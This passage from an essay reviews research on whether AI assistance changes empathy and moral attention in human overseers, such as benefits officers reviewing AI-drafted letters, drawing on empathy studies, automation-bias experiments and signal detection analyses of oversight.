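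These effects are large for about 20 minutes of practice, but they somewhat overstate the practical benefit. GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached participants and scored the results, and the coaching taught exactly the behaviours that counted towards the score. Only 22% of coached participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those who got no training.

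Kumar and colleagues checked the scores against human opinion by showing 150 people pairs of conversations and asking which would make someone feel more heard. People generally preferred the higher-scoring one. The researchers say that a gain as large as the coach's would lead people to prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time, though their own regression implies closer to 58%. That is still an improvement, but a person reading both conversations would often miss it.

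The study also found almost no connection between feeling empathy and expressing it. People's ratings of their own general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the AI scorer rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't know how to show it.

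Participants in the coaching study learned to write more supportive messages, but nobody measured whether they cared more afterwards. An agency could use the same training to make its refusal letters sound kinder without reversing any refusals. The difference between expressing empathy and feeling it also weakens some of the evidence on the other side, because people in Shastry and Gray's studies who offered fewer empathic responses may have felt as much as everyone else.

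For an overseer, the most useful part of the training is probably learning to ask open questions. An officer who habitually asks "What was going on that week?" will hear about the hospital stay even if they feel nothing for the claimant. But the participants knew their task was to support someone in trouble, so they didn't have to notice the trouble first, whereas nobody tells the officer which claimant has a problem. Kumar and colleagues also didn't retest them later, so the habit may not have lasted.

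Practice with AI doesn't always help. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors practise on AI patients in a single 75-minute session. One group received AI feedback on what they wrote, as in Kumar's study, and became better at asking questions and reflecting back what patients had said. Their empathy scores rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Among counsellors who practised without feedback, empathy fell by about half a standard deviation.

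Louie and colleagues think the patients' reactions explain the fall. The AI patients were sceptical when counsellors suggested solutions, so the counsellors learned to suggest fewer. But the patients reacted the same way to empathic and unempathic replies, so the counsellors gradually stopped bothering with empathy. Kumar's untrained group didn't get worse, so the result may depend on how the patients behave or how long people practise. If the explanation is right, people who work from files, such as insurance claims, could also lose empathy, because a file doesn't react to it.

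### How much comes from using AI?

Most of these experiments compare one kind of AI with another, or an AI with a person. Very few compare people who use AI with people who don't, which is the comparison relevant to the worry about overseers.

| Effect | What differed between the groups | Would an ordinary AI assistant cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less effort to empathise | How capable of empathy AI seemed, or whether it had already supported someone | Only if users think it is doing the caring |
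| Seeing people as less human | Whether the AI seemed emotional | Probably not, if it only analyses files |
| Less punishment of selfish people | Whether an AI or a human had been unfair | No, unless it treats users unfairly |
| Less willingness to make amends | Whether a reply flattered or disapproved | Only if it flatters, and a person could do the same |
| More requests for cheating | How people gave their instructions | Mainly if it lets them set vague goals |
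| Lower fantasy scores | Whether students used a chatbot | Possibly, but the evidence comes from 22 students |
| Better expressed empathy | Whether people got coaching | No, because it requires feedback |

The die-roll game included people who didn't use a machine. Honesty was 95% among them and 75% among people who did use one, even when they had to spell out every lie. The drop is more likely an effect of having someone or something else do the reporting than of using AI as such, because people asked human agents to cheat about as often as they asked machines.

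There is little evidence so far that using AI makes people treat others worse, whatever the AI's design and whatever they believe about it. This is partly because few researchers have looked for such an effect, and Karl's study was too small to detect any but a very large one.

Use and belief may also be harder to separate over time. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. It asked 89 of them to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the rest used technology as usual. The regular users came to see AI as more empathic, by about 26 percentage points. In Ibrahim's three-week experiment, people also felt increasingly understood by the AI, even the neutral version.

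If believing that AI has empathy leads people to offload their own, and talking to AI strengthens that belief, then using AI could eventually have the same effect as the belief had in Shastry and Gray's experiments. Nobody has tested both steps in the same people. The evidence that talking to AI strengthens the belief also comes from people who told a chatbot about their own problems. An officer who spends all day reading AI summaries of other people's problems may never come to think of the system as caring about anyone, and so would have nothing to offload empathy to.

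## Would an overseer with less empathy judge worse?

Some philosophers and psychologists think a benefits officer might make better decisions if AI assistance dulled the officer's empathy for claimants, because they consider empathy a poor guide to what people need or deserve. Most people would assume the decisions would get worse.

### The case against relying on empathy

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom both object mainly to affective empathy. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) argues that moral judgement doesn't require it. People condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone it harms, and massacres with too many victims to imagine. Once someone has learned that stealing is wrong, recognising an act as theft is enough to make them angry about it.

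Prinz also argues that empathy makes judgement worse, because it responds to the wrong things. In one brain-imaging study he cites, white and Chinese participants each responded more to the pain of their own group than to that of the other. People also feel more for those nearby, and more for sweet children than for bratty teenagers who may need more help. Jurors give harsher sentences when victims are visibly emotional, and lighter ones when defendants show regret, though neither display proves much about what happened. In a benefits office, the same bias would favour claimants who send moving letters, which a chatbot can now write for them.

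In an essay also called *Against Empathy*, Bloom (2014) adds that empathy connects people to particular individuals and is insensitive to numbers. In *The Trouble with Empathy*, a Guernica interview, he says it makes people care more about one little girl stuck in a well than about climate change. He still wants people to be kind and compassionate, and to use reason to decide whom to help.

Empathy could easily lead an overseer to help one person while missing a larger harm to many. Suppose a father writes to the benefits office that he is about to lose £80 a week, and encloses a photograph of his daughter. The letter upsets the officer, who spends all day on the case and wins the money back. That week, a software update has dropped a £9 heating supplement from 400 other claims. Those households lose £3,600 a week between them, 45 times what the father stood to lose, but none of them has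 complained, because their letters show only the total. The officer could have found the error in an hour by comparing payments before and after the update.

The officer's feelings drew attention to the smaller harm. But an officer who felt nothing might have ignored both the father and the 400 households. Prinz and Bloom's argument therefore also requires that concern or a sense of justice will guide people once they stop relying on empathy.

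*Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson et al., 1995) provides more direct evidence that empathy can distort a decision. In two experiments, participants decided how to allocate help among several people, and those led to feel empathy for one person were more likely to favour that person unfairly. Prinz describes the result as letting a patient jump the queue past others who had waited longer. This is fairly close to an officer's work, but the researchers directed empathy at only one person, so the experiments don't show what would happen if participants had imagined everyone in the queue.

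### Do people really favour a single victim?

The best-known evidence for Bloom's point about numbers is the identified-victim effect, the tendency to help a particular person more readily than people known only as statistics. Kogut and Ritov found in *The identified victim effect* (2005) that identifying a single victim made people more willing to contribute, while identifying the members of a group made almost no difference. People also felt the most distress over a single identified victim.

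Later research found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. The effect seemed reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal showed a photograph of a child in poverty. It did not appear in field experiments, according to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*.

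*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying a victim affected people's feelings but didn't make them willing to donate more. In one study, people who read a personal letter from parents about a child's cancer said they would give less than people who read about a hospital's work. Feelings still had some influence, because asking people to rate their emotions before deciding on a donation raised the amount. All the donations were hypothetical.

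These results weaken one part of Bloom's argument, because a name and a photograph seem to affect decisions less than he assumes. They also make it less likely that showing reviewers the person behind a case will be enough to change their decisions.

The evidence better supports the point about numbers. In the first study by Moche and colleagues, participants considered buying Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those asked only how much they would give to the group offered about $47 on average, while those who first said how much they would give to one child offered the group about $90. The children's needs were the same, so people who had thought only about the group had apparently not given its size much weight. An officer who finds the heating error could likewise take account of its scale without feeling 400 times as bad, by first deciding how much trouble one household's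 loss would justify and then remembering that there are 400 households.

It is less clear that teaching people to distrust their sympathy would help. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reported that people who learned about the bias toward identified victims gave less to those victims and no more to unidentified ones. If so, training an officer this way might cost the father his £80 without helping the 400 households. But FORRT's atlas of replications records a failed attempt to repeat the study in 2024. The replication found no identified-victim effect, so the original result is weak evidence about how to correct that bias.

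All of this is indirect evidence about overseers, because donors decide whether to give away their own money, while an officer decides what someone is owed. An officer may follow the rules whatever they feel, or may have to get through so many files so quickly that their feelings have little effect on the result.

### What perspective-taking and concern add

*Empathy and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2016) accepts that affective empathy is unreliable, but points out that some moral judgements depend on what someone was thinking. For example, whether Emily is to blame for hurting Joe's feelings depends partly on what she intended. Imagining her position makes people more likely to recognise an excuse, as the officer failed to do when the summary read "no good reason given".

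Imagination can't supply the missing fact, though. An officer who pictures the claimant's morning might imagine a hospital bed or a hangover. Picturing it does give the officer a reason to doubt the summary, and the discharge note or a phone call can then settle the matter. Prinz would add that this doesn't require sharing the claimant's feelings, because people can learn of someone's distress from what that person says. He seems to be right, so Kauppinen's point supports perspective-taking more than affective empathy.

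The officer also has to care enough to check. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), Batson argues that empathic concern motivates people to improve another person's welfare for its own sake, and reports that 35 years of laboratory experiments strongly support this. In some experiments, participants accepted electric shocks rather than watch another person receive them.

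*Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping?* argues that people make real sacrifices when they see the other person as part of themselves, and that empathy alone produces superficial help at best. Prinz also cites evidence that empathy encourages helping only when the help requires little or no sacrifice.

Willingness to do small favours would be enough for much oversight work. An officer can open the fourth page of the attachments in ten seconds, and the discharge note there would save the claimant's income. Telling a manager that the whole system makes unfair decisions is much harder, and anger at the injustice might motivate an officer better than concern would.

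People can also be concerned about someone whose own feelings don't show that anything is wrong. Prinz's example is a drug addict who has just taken another hit. Someone who shared the addict's feelings would be euphoric, while someone concerned about the addict would be worried. Similarly, the 400 households don't know about the missing supplement and aren't upset, so the officer has no distress to share but still has good reason to be concerned.

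### Does recognising a wrong depend on empathy?

The philosopher Michael Slote gives empathy a much larger role in moral judgment. As Kauppinen explains Slote's view, someone who helps the homeless feels warmth towards them, and an observer approves by coming to feel that warmth too. An observer disapproves by feeling a chill when someone acts coldly. Kauppinen objects that an observer who shared the helper's warmth would feel warm towards the homeless, not the helper. Prinz objects that people who disapprove of a robbery feel angry, not chilly.

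Slote's theory also has trouble with AI drafts. If an AI system without feelings writes a humiliating letter, the officer cannot pick up coldness from its author, yet the letter is still humiliating. Slote could reply that the officer reacts to the indifference of the agency that sends it.

Martin Hoffman, a psychologist who defends empathy, warns that it favours people who are similar to us or physically present. Kauppinen draws on Hoffman to make the more modest claim that empathy helps people acquire good moral rules. Someone who has often shared the hurt of cheated friends comes to disapprove of cheating in general, and then doesn't need to empathise with each new victim. Prinz thinks children could learn the same rules from punishment and imitation. Kauppinen replies that this doesn't explain why parents chose to teach those rules.

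Even if Hoffman and Kauppinen are right about how people acquire moral rules, an experienced officer learned them long before the AI system arrived. An officer whose empathy has faded would still know that a hospital stay excuses a missed appointment. Kauppinen expects people who lack empathy to judge badly mainly when the rules they have learned conflict or give no answer, though he knew of no study that had tested this. If he is right, officers with less empathy would do as well as their colleagues on hospital stays, but worse on a claimant who missed her appointment because her disabled son's carer had quit that morning. An agency could test this by giving officers both routine and unfamiliar cases, but an audit of routine files would not detect the difference.

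The evidence from people with unusually little empathy is mixed. An early study found that psychopathic offenders couldn't distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention. In a later study that Kauppinen describes, Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders to sort 16 transgressions into the two kinds. Offenders with high overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, though the emotional part of the score alone was related to performance. Psychopathy can also involve problems with reasoning and self-control, so psychopathic offenders are hardly comparable to an officer who has become a little less empathic at work.

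*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 "effective altruists", who try to give where their money does the most good, and 176 members of the public. The organ donors scored higher than the public on empathic concern. The effective altruists did better than the public on reasoning tests but worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Both groups of altruists chose effective charities over ineffective ones more often than the public did.

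So people can allocate help well without being especially good at reading emotions. But within both altruist groups, people with higher empathy scores chose effective charities more often, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. Law and colleagues take this as evidence that arguments against empathy may be misguided.

The study is weaker evidence against Bloom than it sounds. Its empathy score combined empathic concern, awareness of one's own emotions and low psychopathy, none of which is the same as sharing another person's feelings. Bloom could accept that more compassionate people make better choices, since he recommends compassion. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that an officer who became less empathic would start choosing worse.

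### Why feeling more can make people look away

Psychologists call the discomfort of sharing someone's suffering empathic distress. An officer distressed by a claimant's frightened letter can get relief by helping the claimant or, usually more quickly, by not reading any further. Prinz cites evidence that this distress can interfere with helping, and suggests that it can also make people defensive and accusatory. The officer might decide that the claimant is exaggerating, which makes it easier to stop reading.

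Empathic concern, by contrast, aims to make the claimant better off, and closing the letter doesn't do that. An AI assistant could make an officer more or less likely to avoid thinking about a distressing case. Approving the draft is a convenient escape because it removes the letter from the screen and counts as a finished case. But a calm summary might let an easily distressed officer keep thinking about a case they would otherwise avoid.

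Bloom makes a broader claim about people who do this sort of work for years. The Dish's *We Shouldn’t Feel Each Other’s Pain?* (2014) quotes him as saying that experiencing others' pain "is exhausting and leads to burnout". In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, he says that the best doctors and therapists don't feel the suffering of others. This is plausible, but it is a general observation that doesn't measure their decisions. To test it, researchers could compare how often detached and emotionally involved doctors notice what a patient needs, and check whether this changes as the doctors become exhausted.

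The studies of health workers that Papachristou and colleagues reviewed don't clearly support detachment. In one study, people with more empathy tended to be more ethically sensitive, which may soften the effects of emotional exhaustion. Another found that empathy and concern for others fell when staff communicated under stress. Exhaustion may therefore reduce empathy as well as result from it.

The Ford recall coordinator shows how detachment can go wrong, because he seems to have lost his concern for human well-being, which Bloom would want him to keep. An agency that tried to protect its officers from distress could cause the same loss if it also removed their reasons to care.

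### What different oversight tasks need

Overseers do several quite different jobs, and a loss of empathy would affect some of them much more than others.

| Task | Example | What it mainly needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a calculation | The system may have added up a claimant's income wrongly | Arithmetic and patience |
| Finding a harm spread across many people | 400 households lose their heating supplement | Comparing totals, and concern for people who haven't complained |
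| Judging an excuse | A claimant misses an appointment | Perspective-taking, then checking the facts |
| Spotting a humiliating reply | A polite letter hurts a bereaved claimant | Perspective-taking |
| Spotting an unfair exception | The rules excuse one claimant but not another with an equally good reason | Perspective-taking and a principle of fairness |
| Challenging the whole system | A savings target is causing wrongful refusals | Concern or anger, and courage |

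A humiliating reply can pass every factual check. Suppose a draft tells a widow that her payment will go down because her household costs have fallen since her husband's death. The figures are correct and the tone is polite. An officer who imagines her opening it the week after the funeral will see what is wrong with it. The officer doesn't have to share her grief to see this, and an officer overwhelmed by it might approve the letter just to stop looking at it.

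To recognise an unfair exception, an overseer has to take more than one person's perspective. If the system excuses patients who were in hospital but not a woman who spent the night there with her dying mother, an overseer who imagines both situations sees that the woman deserves the same treatment as the patients. Feeling strongly for only one person could create a new unfairness, as it did when Batson's participants favoured one person. Papachristou and colleagues similarly report that cognitive empathy, not affective empathy, motivates people to promote justice for others.

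Moral attention is therefore a better target for an agency than affective empathy. It extends to people who write badly, live far away or don't know that anything has gone wrong, so an overseer who has it would notice both the heating error and the widow's letter. Affective empathy is unreliable for the letter and almost useless for the heating error.

Attention probably can't last without some concern, because an officer who doesn't care what happens to claimants has little reason to keep looking. Schmocker's finding that empathic concern strongly predicted moral sensitivity also suggests this, despite the problems with that test. Officers can also focus on the wrong case, as happened with the father's letter, so they still need routine comparisons to find harms that nobody complains about.

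This affects how an agency should interpret a fall in empathy. If officers shared claimants' feelings less after two years with an AI system but found as many hospital notes, humiliating letters and missing supplements, their judgement would not have suffered in the ways that matter most to claimants. Stable empathy scores would falsely reassure the agency if officers were finding fewer of these details.

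## What do experiments show about people overseeing AI?

Experiments in which people oversee an AI system rarely measure empathy. They record what people approve, reject or overlook, which affects claimants more directly than empathy does. But two overseers can overlook the same number of harmful outputs for different reasons, and an agency that mistakes one reason for another will probably choose the wrong remedy.

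### Two ways to miss more

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory describes each overseer with two numbers, sensitivity (how well they tell bad outputs from good ones) and the criterion (how suspicious they must be before they object).

Suppose the benefits system drafts 1,000 letters, and 20 of them would wrongly harm a claimant.

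| Officer | Sensitivity | Harmful drafts caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good reviewer | 2 | About 17 | About 155 |
| More trusting (criterion higher by 1) | 2 | About 10 | About 22 |
| Less perceptive (same false-alarm rate) | 1 | About 10 | About 155 |
| Less perceptive but very suspicious | 1 | About 17 | About 490 |

The more trusting officer and the less perceptive officer each miss about ten harmful drafts. The trusting officer can still tell good drafts from bad ones but lets more doubtful ones through, so the agency could help by explaining how a wrongful refusal harms a claimant and asking the officer to object more readily. That wouldn't do much for the less perceptive officer, who could get back to catching 17 only by sending back about half of all drafts. This officer needs better information, more time or more practice.

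*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas. Let H be the share of harmful drafts that an officer catches, and F the share of harmless drafts that the officer objects to. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

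The good reviewer catches 84% of harmful drafts and objects to 16% of harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. The more trusting officer catches 50% and objects to 2.3%, which gives the same sensitivity but a criterion of 1. The less perceptive officer catches 50% and objects to 16%, which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0.5. This officer's criterion is higher than the good reviewer's, even though both object to harmless drafts equally often, because the formula measures the criterion from a midpoint that moves when sensitivity changes. An agency should therefore look at how often officers object to harmless drafts as well as at the criterion.

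Growing trust can look like an improvement on ordinary performance measures. The more trusting officer handles about 97% of drafts correctly, and about 31% of their objections are justified. For the good reviewer, the figures are about 84% and 10%. An officer who approved every draft would be right 98% of the time.

A higher criterion is sometimes right, because false alarms waste time and delay other people's payments. The best criterion depends on how rare harmful drafts are and how bad each kind of error is. With 49 harmless drafts for every harmful one, the good reviewer's criterion is ideal if missing a harmful draft is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and the more trusting officer's is ideal if it is only about seven times as bad. A false alarm might waste ten minutes, while a wrongful refusal might make a claimant lose her home, so an agency should usually prefer the more suspicious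 officer.

A loss of moral attention would probably show up mostly as lower sensitivity, because an officer who no longer wonders why people miss appointments can't tell the woman with the hospital note from someone who forgot. But sensitivity would also fall if the agency stopped giving officers the attachments. And an officer who notices the problem but no longer cares enough to object would have a higher criterion instead.

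### Responsibility for a crashing drone

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system limits an overseer's choices. In the study, 274 people watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone, along with readings such as its battery level and the wind speed. Near the end of each flight something went wrong. For example, the camera failed or the drone got too close to some trees. The overseer then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

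Every participant saw six possible actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, and participants could select only from the rest. In the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the system never greyed it out. People with one option therefore had almost no way to choose wrongly, and they decided faster and more accurately than the other groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options.

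On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six.

The result fits the idea that an interface can act as a moral buffer, but people with only one option also had good reason to feel less responsible. They had saved nine drones by pressing the only available button, then lost one by pressing it again. People in the other groups had already crashed some drones through their own choices, so they had learned that a crash could be their fault. The experiment can't separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having made mistakes.

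It is also a little worrying that people with two options felt responsible for the final crash, even though they couldn't have prevented it either. The appearance of choice seems to be enough to make people feel responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which make overseers feel responsible without giving them control. For example, a benefits agency could add a "send back" button that returns the same letter an hour later.

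Feeling responsible is different from feeling empathy. The experiment measured responsibility with one question about a drone, and included no question about how participants felt about anyone the drone might hurt. An officer who feels entirely responsible for a wrongful refusal may worry only about a reprimand, while one who blames the system may still phone the claimant because they feel sorry for her.

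The experiment also could not have shown a change in sensitivity or criterion, because the AI made no error that an overseer could have caught. Participants could reject every action, and people with one option did so in 22 of about 700 decisions, compared with 11 or fewer in each of the other groups. This is weak evidence that having one option didn't make them more compliant, but rejecting every action never saved a drone.

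The same participants also rated their work several times during the session of about 40 minutes. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one flight, people with one option found the task about as important and meaningful as people with six did. By the ninth flight, the gap between the groups had widened by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Overseers who see their work as pointless might well stop looking closely at it. But in this study, people with one option had little to look for, and motivation did not differ significantly between the groups.

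Among participants with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Faas and colleagues therefore suggest that designers pay more attention to autonomy. But people who kept saving drones may have felt more autonomous because they were doing well.

### Following a wrong recommendation

In a 1992 flight simulation, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. About 75% of them did so, although their instruments showed that it was the wrong engine. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues review this and other classic demonstrations of automation bias to distinguish its weak and strong forms.

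An experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives an example of the weak form, where people don't check the evidence. They had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the computer increased errors of omission (failing to act because the system raised no alert) by 33.3% and errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) by 65.8%, compared with no computer advice. Students made errors of commission partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

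Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Jovchevski and colleagues use the study to illustrate a strong form of deference to AI, in which people follow it despite having seen contrary evidence.

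A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues isolates the effect of the AI label more clearly. Participants saw another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice before choosing whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

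Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence because the person means no harm but hasn't taken the care the job requires. In the strong form, an officer who reads the discharge note has taken some care, but then replaces a reason about this claimant with a general belief that the system is reliable. If the claimant asks why she lost her money, telling her that the system is usually right doesn't explain the decision in her case. Agencies keep a person in the process so that someone will be willing to challenge the recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error from such deference can be morally worse than the same error by a fully automatic system.

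When an officer with strong automation bias makes a mistake, it is not evidence that their moral attention has faded, because they noticed the relevant fact and may even have felt sorry for the woman. An officer with weak bias, however, may have stopped noticing claimants.

Some cases that look like automation bias are not. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if the person could reasonably have used it. If officers have ninety seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, the agency is at fault for setting that quota.

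Critics of the strong form point out that deferring to a good system may be rational when you are unsure of your own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the person is. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's data include too few people with that kind of work, but accepts its high-risk label because the AI has usually been right.

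That reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, but less so for the pathologists. They couldn't know in advance which of the 67 changes would be improvements, and accepting advice that turns out to be wrong doesn't by itself show that someone was too trusting.

The increase in cooperation after AI advice looks like a change of criterion, because people learned nothing new about the other player from the label. The medical students' errors look more like lower sensitivity, because people who check less have less information to judge by. Both interpretations are guesses, because calculating criterion or sensitivity requires knowing how often people rejected correct recommendations as well as how often they accepted wrong ones.

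*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It used signal detection theory to compare AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh different hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before deciding, which is a change of criterion. In the benefits office, an officer who accepts drafts on less evidence would have to be more suspicious of a draft before objecting to it. The study compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that AI assistance in general makes people accept less evidence.

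### Do overseers correct unfair outputs?

The largest of these experiments with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or loan.

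The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks for the researchers, adding up numbers and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had added well or repaid generously. Some professionals decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" one that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

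Participants followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

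Even this weak influence was enough to change who got chosen:

| Assistance | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Human oversight didn't stop the generic AI from introducing discrimination against women. Participants also had their own preferences, such as favouring applicants of their own nationality, and acted on them about as much with either AI as with none. So the professionals ignored much of the AI's advice without getting better at rejecting the unfair part.

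The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, so the experiment didn't test moral attention, which means noticing without a prompt. Despite the warning, participants relied on the discriminatory system as much as others relied on the fair one. They may not have cared enough about discrimination, or they may have cared more about their earnings. In interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers afterwards, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, so some may have objected to discrimination but not known whether they were supposed to act.

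In signal detection terms, the participants showed almost no sensitivity to whether their system was fair. This measure can't explain why, because it is based only on what people accept and reject. An officer who notices an injustice and accepts it anyway produces the same figures as one who never notices it. The experiment also doesn't show that AI had reduced participants' sensitivity, because nobody tested them on the same task beforehand.

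EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for a reviewer who can only choose between two applicants, but overseers with more freedom may do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured gender balance in recruiting with a fairness score where higher is better. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The candidates that recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, close to the 0.813 that recruiters achieved by searching manually.

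Results were fairest when recruiters searched manually after looking through the AI's recommendations, fairer than with manual searching alone. An unbalanced list may have made them more aware of whom it left out, though the scores don't show what they were thinking. The scores also rate whole shortlists, so they can't separate sensitivity from criterion. A recruiter could improve the balance by noticing well-qualified women whom the AI had ranked too low, or by adding women without looking closely at any of them.

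*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made AI-assisted parole decisions fairer. Such explanations work by prompting people, so the result doesn't show whether someone who gets used to them would notice an unfair decision without an explanation.

### Risk scores change what people weigh

A system can influence an overseer without recommending anything. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) gave 2,140 Americans descriptions of either applicants for a government home improvement loan or defendants awaiting trial. Some participants also saw a score that estimated the risk of a bad outcome, such as failing to repay the loan, but gave no advice about what to do.

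Such a score could change decisions by changing how risky someone seems or by making people give risk more weight. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked some participants only to estimate risk and others only to make decisions, because estimating risk could itself have made people pay more attention to it when deciding.

The loans were meant to help people on low incomes who couldn't borrow affordably from a bank. With the score, participants' estimates of the average applicant's risk fell from 38.5% to 24.3% and became more accurate. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, although the lower estimates should have led to more loans. For an applicant whose perceived risk was 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% without the score to 18.8% with it. The score seems to have corrected participants' overestimates of risk but made them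 less willing to accept it.

In the pretrial cases, the score made participants more likely to release defendants who seemed low-risk and to detain those who seemed high-risk. Participants detained fewer people overall, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Simulations suggested that the extra weight participants gave to risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points.

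Participants apparently didn't realise that the score had changed how they decided. Those who saw it were less likely than the others to say that decisions should depend on risk, even though their own decisions depended more on risk. An officer who sees a fraud score beside every claim could start to treat claimants as suspects while still believing that need comes first.

Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on the worry about moral attention, because it suggests that seeing a risk score can push other considerations aside. But the evidence depends on combining one group's risk estimates with another group's decisions, and only the first group could earn a bonus for accuracy. If the decision-makers paid less attention to the score, they may still have thought that applicants were very risky, and their caution would then look like a new dislike of risk. This probably isn't the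 whole explanation, because their decisions also became slightly worse at separating applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't, and ignoring the score would not cause that.

If the result is right, the loan decisions show a change of criterion, since people refused applicants at a lower level of perceived risk. An officer reviewing drafted refusals would show the equivalent change by needing a stronger reason to object. The pretrial result is harder to classify. Participants became better at separating defendants by risk, but a court must also consider a defendant's liberty and family, and signal detection theory can't determine how much those should count.

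The participants were ordinary members of the public who worked through their cases in about 19 minutes, so judges and loan officers might react differently. An earlier experiment that Green and Chen cite gives some reason to doubt that training prevents the problem. In it, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

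Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, also found that people respond differently to the same score depending on the defendant's race. They asked 554 people to estimate the risk posed by 25 defendants each, with or without a score that did not use race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised their estimates about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy, and more confident participants tended to make worse predictions. This suggests that people were not very sensitive to the score's mistakes, although the study can't show whether using the score had made them less sensitive.

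### Months of assisted work

None of these experiments follows moral attention over months of assisted work. Only the drone study shows a change within a session, and that change was in how people felt about the job. The experiments therefore can't show whether an overseer would recover after a weekend or get steadily worse over two years.

Showing a lasting loss requires comparing officers before and after they work with AI. A benefits agency could do this by testing them with the system off, mixing files with known answers into the ordinary queue. Some files would contain a reason to overturn the refusal of benefits, such as a hospital note, and others would not. The agency would have to record false alarms as well as misses to tell whether an officer had become more trusting or less perceptive.

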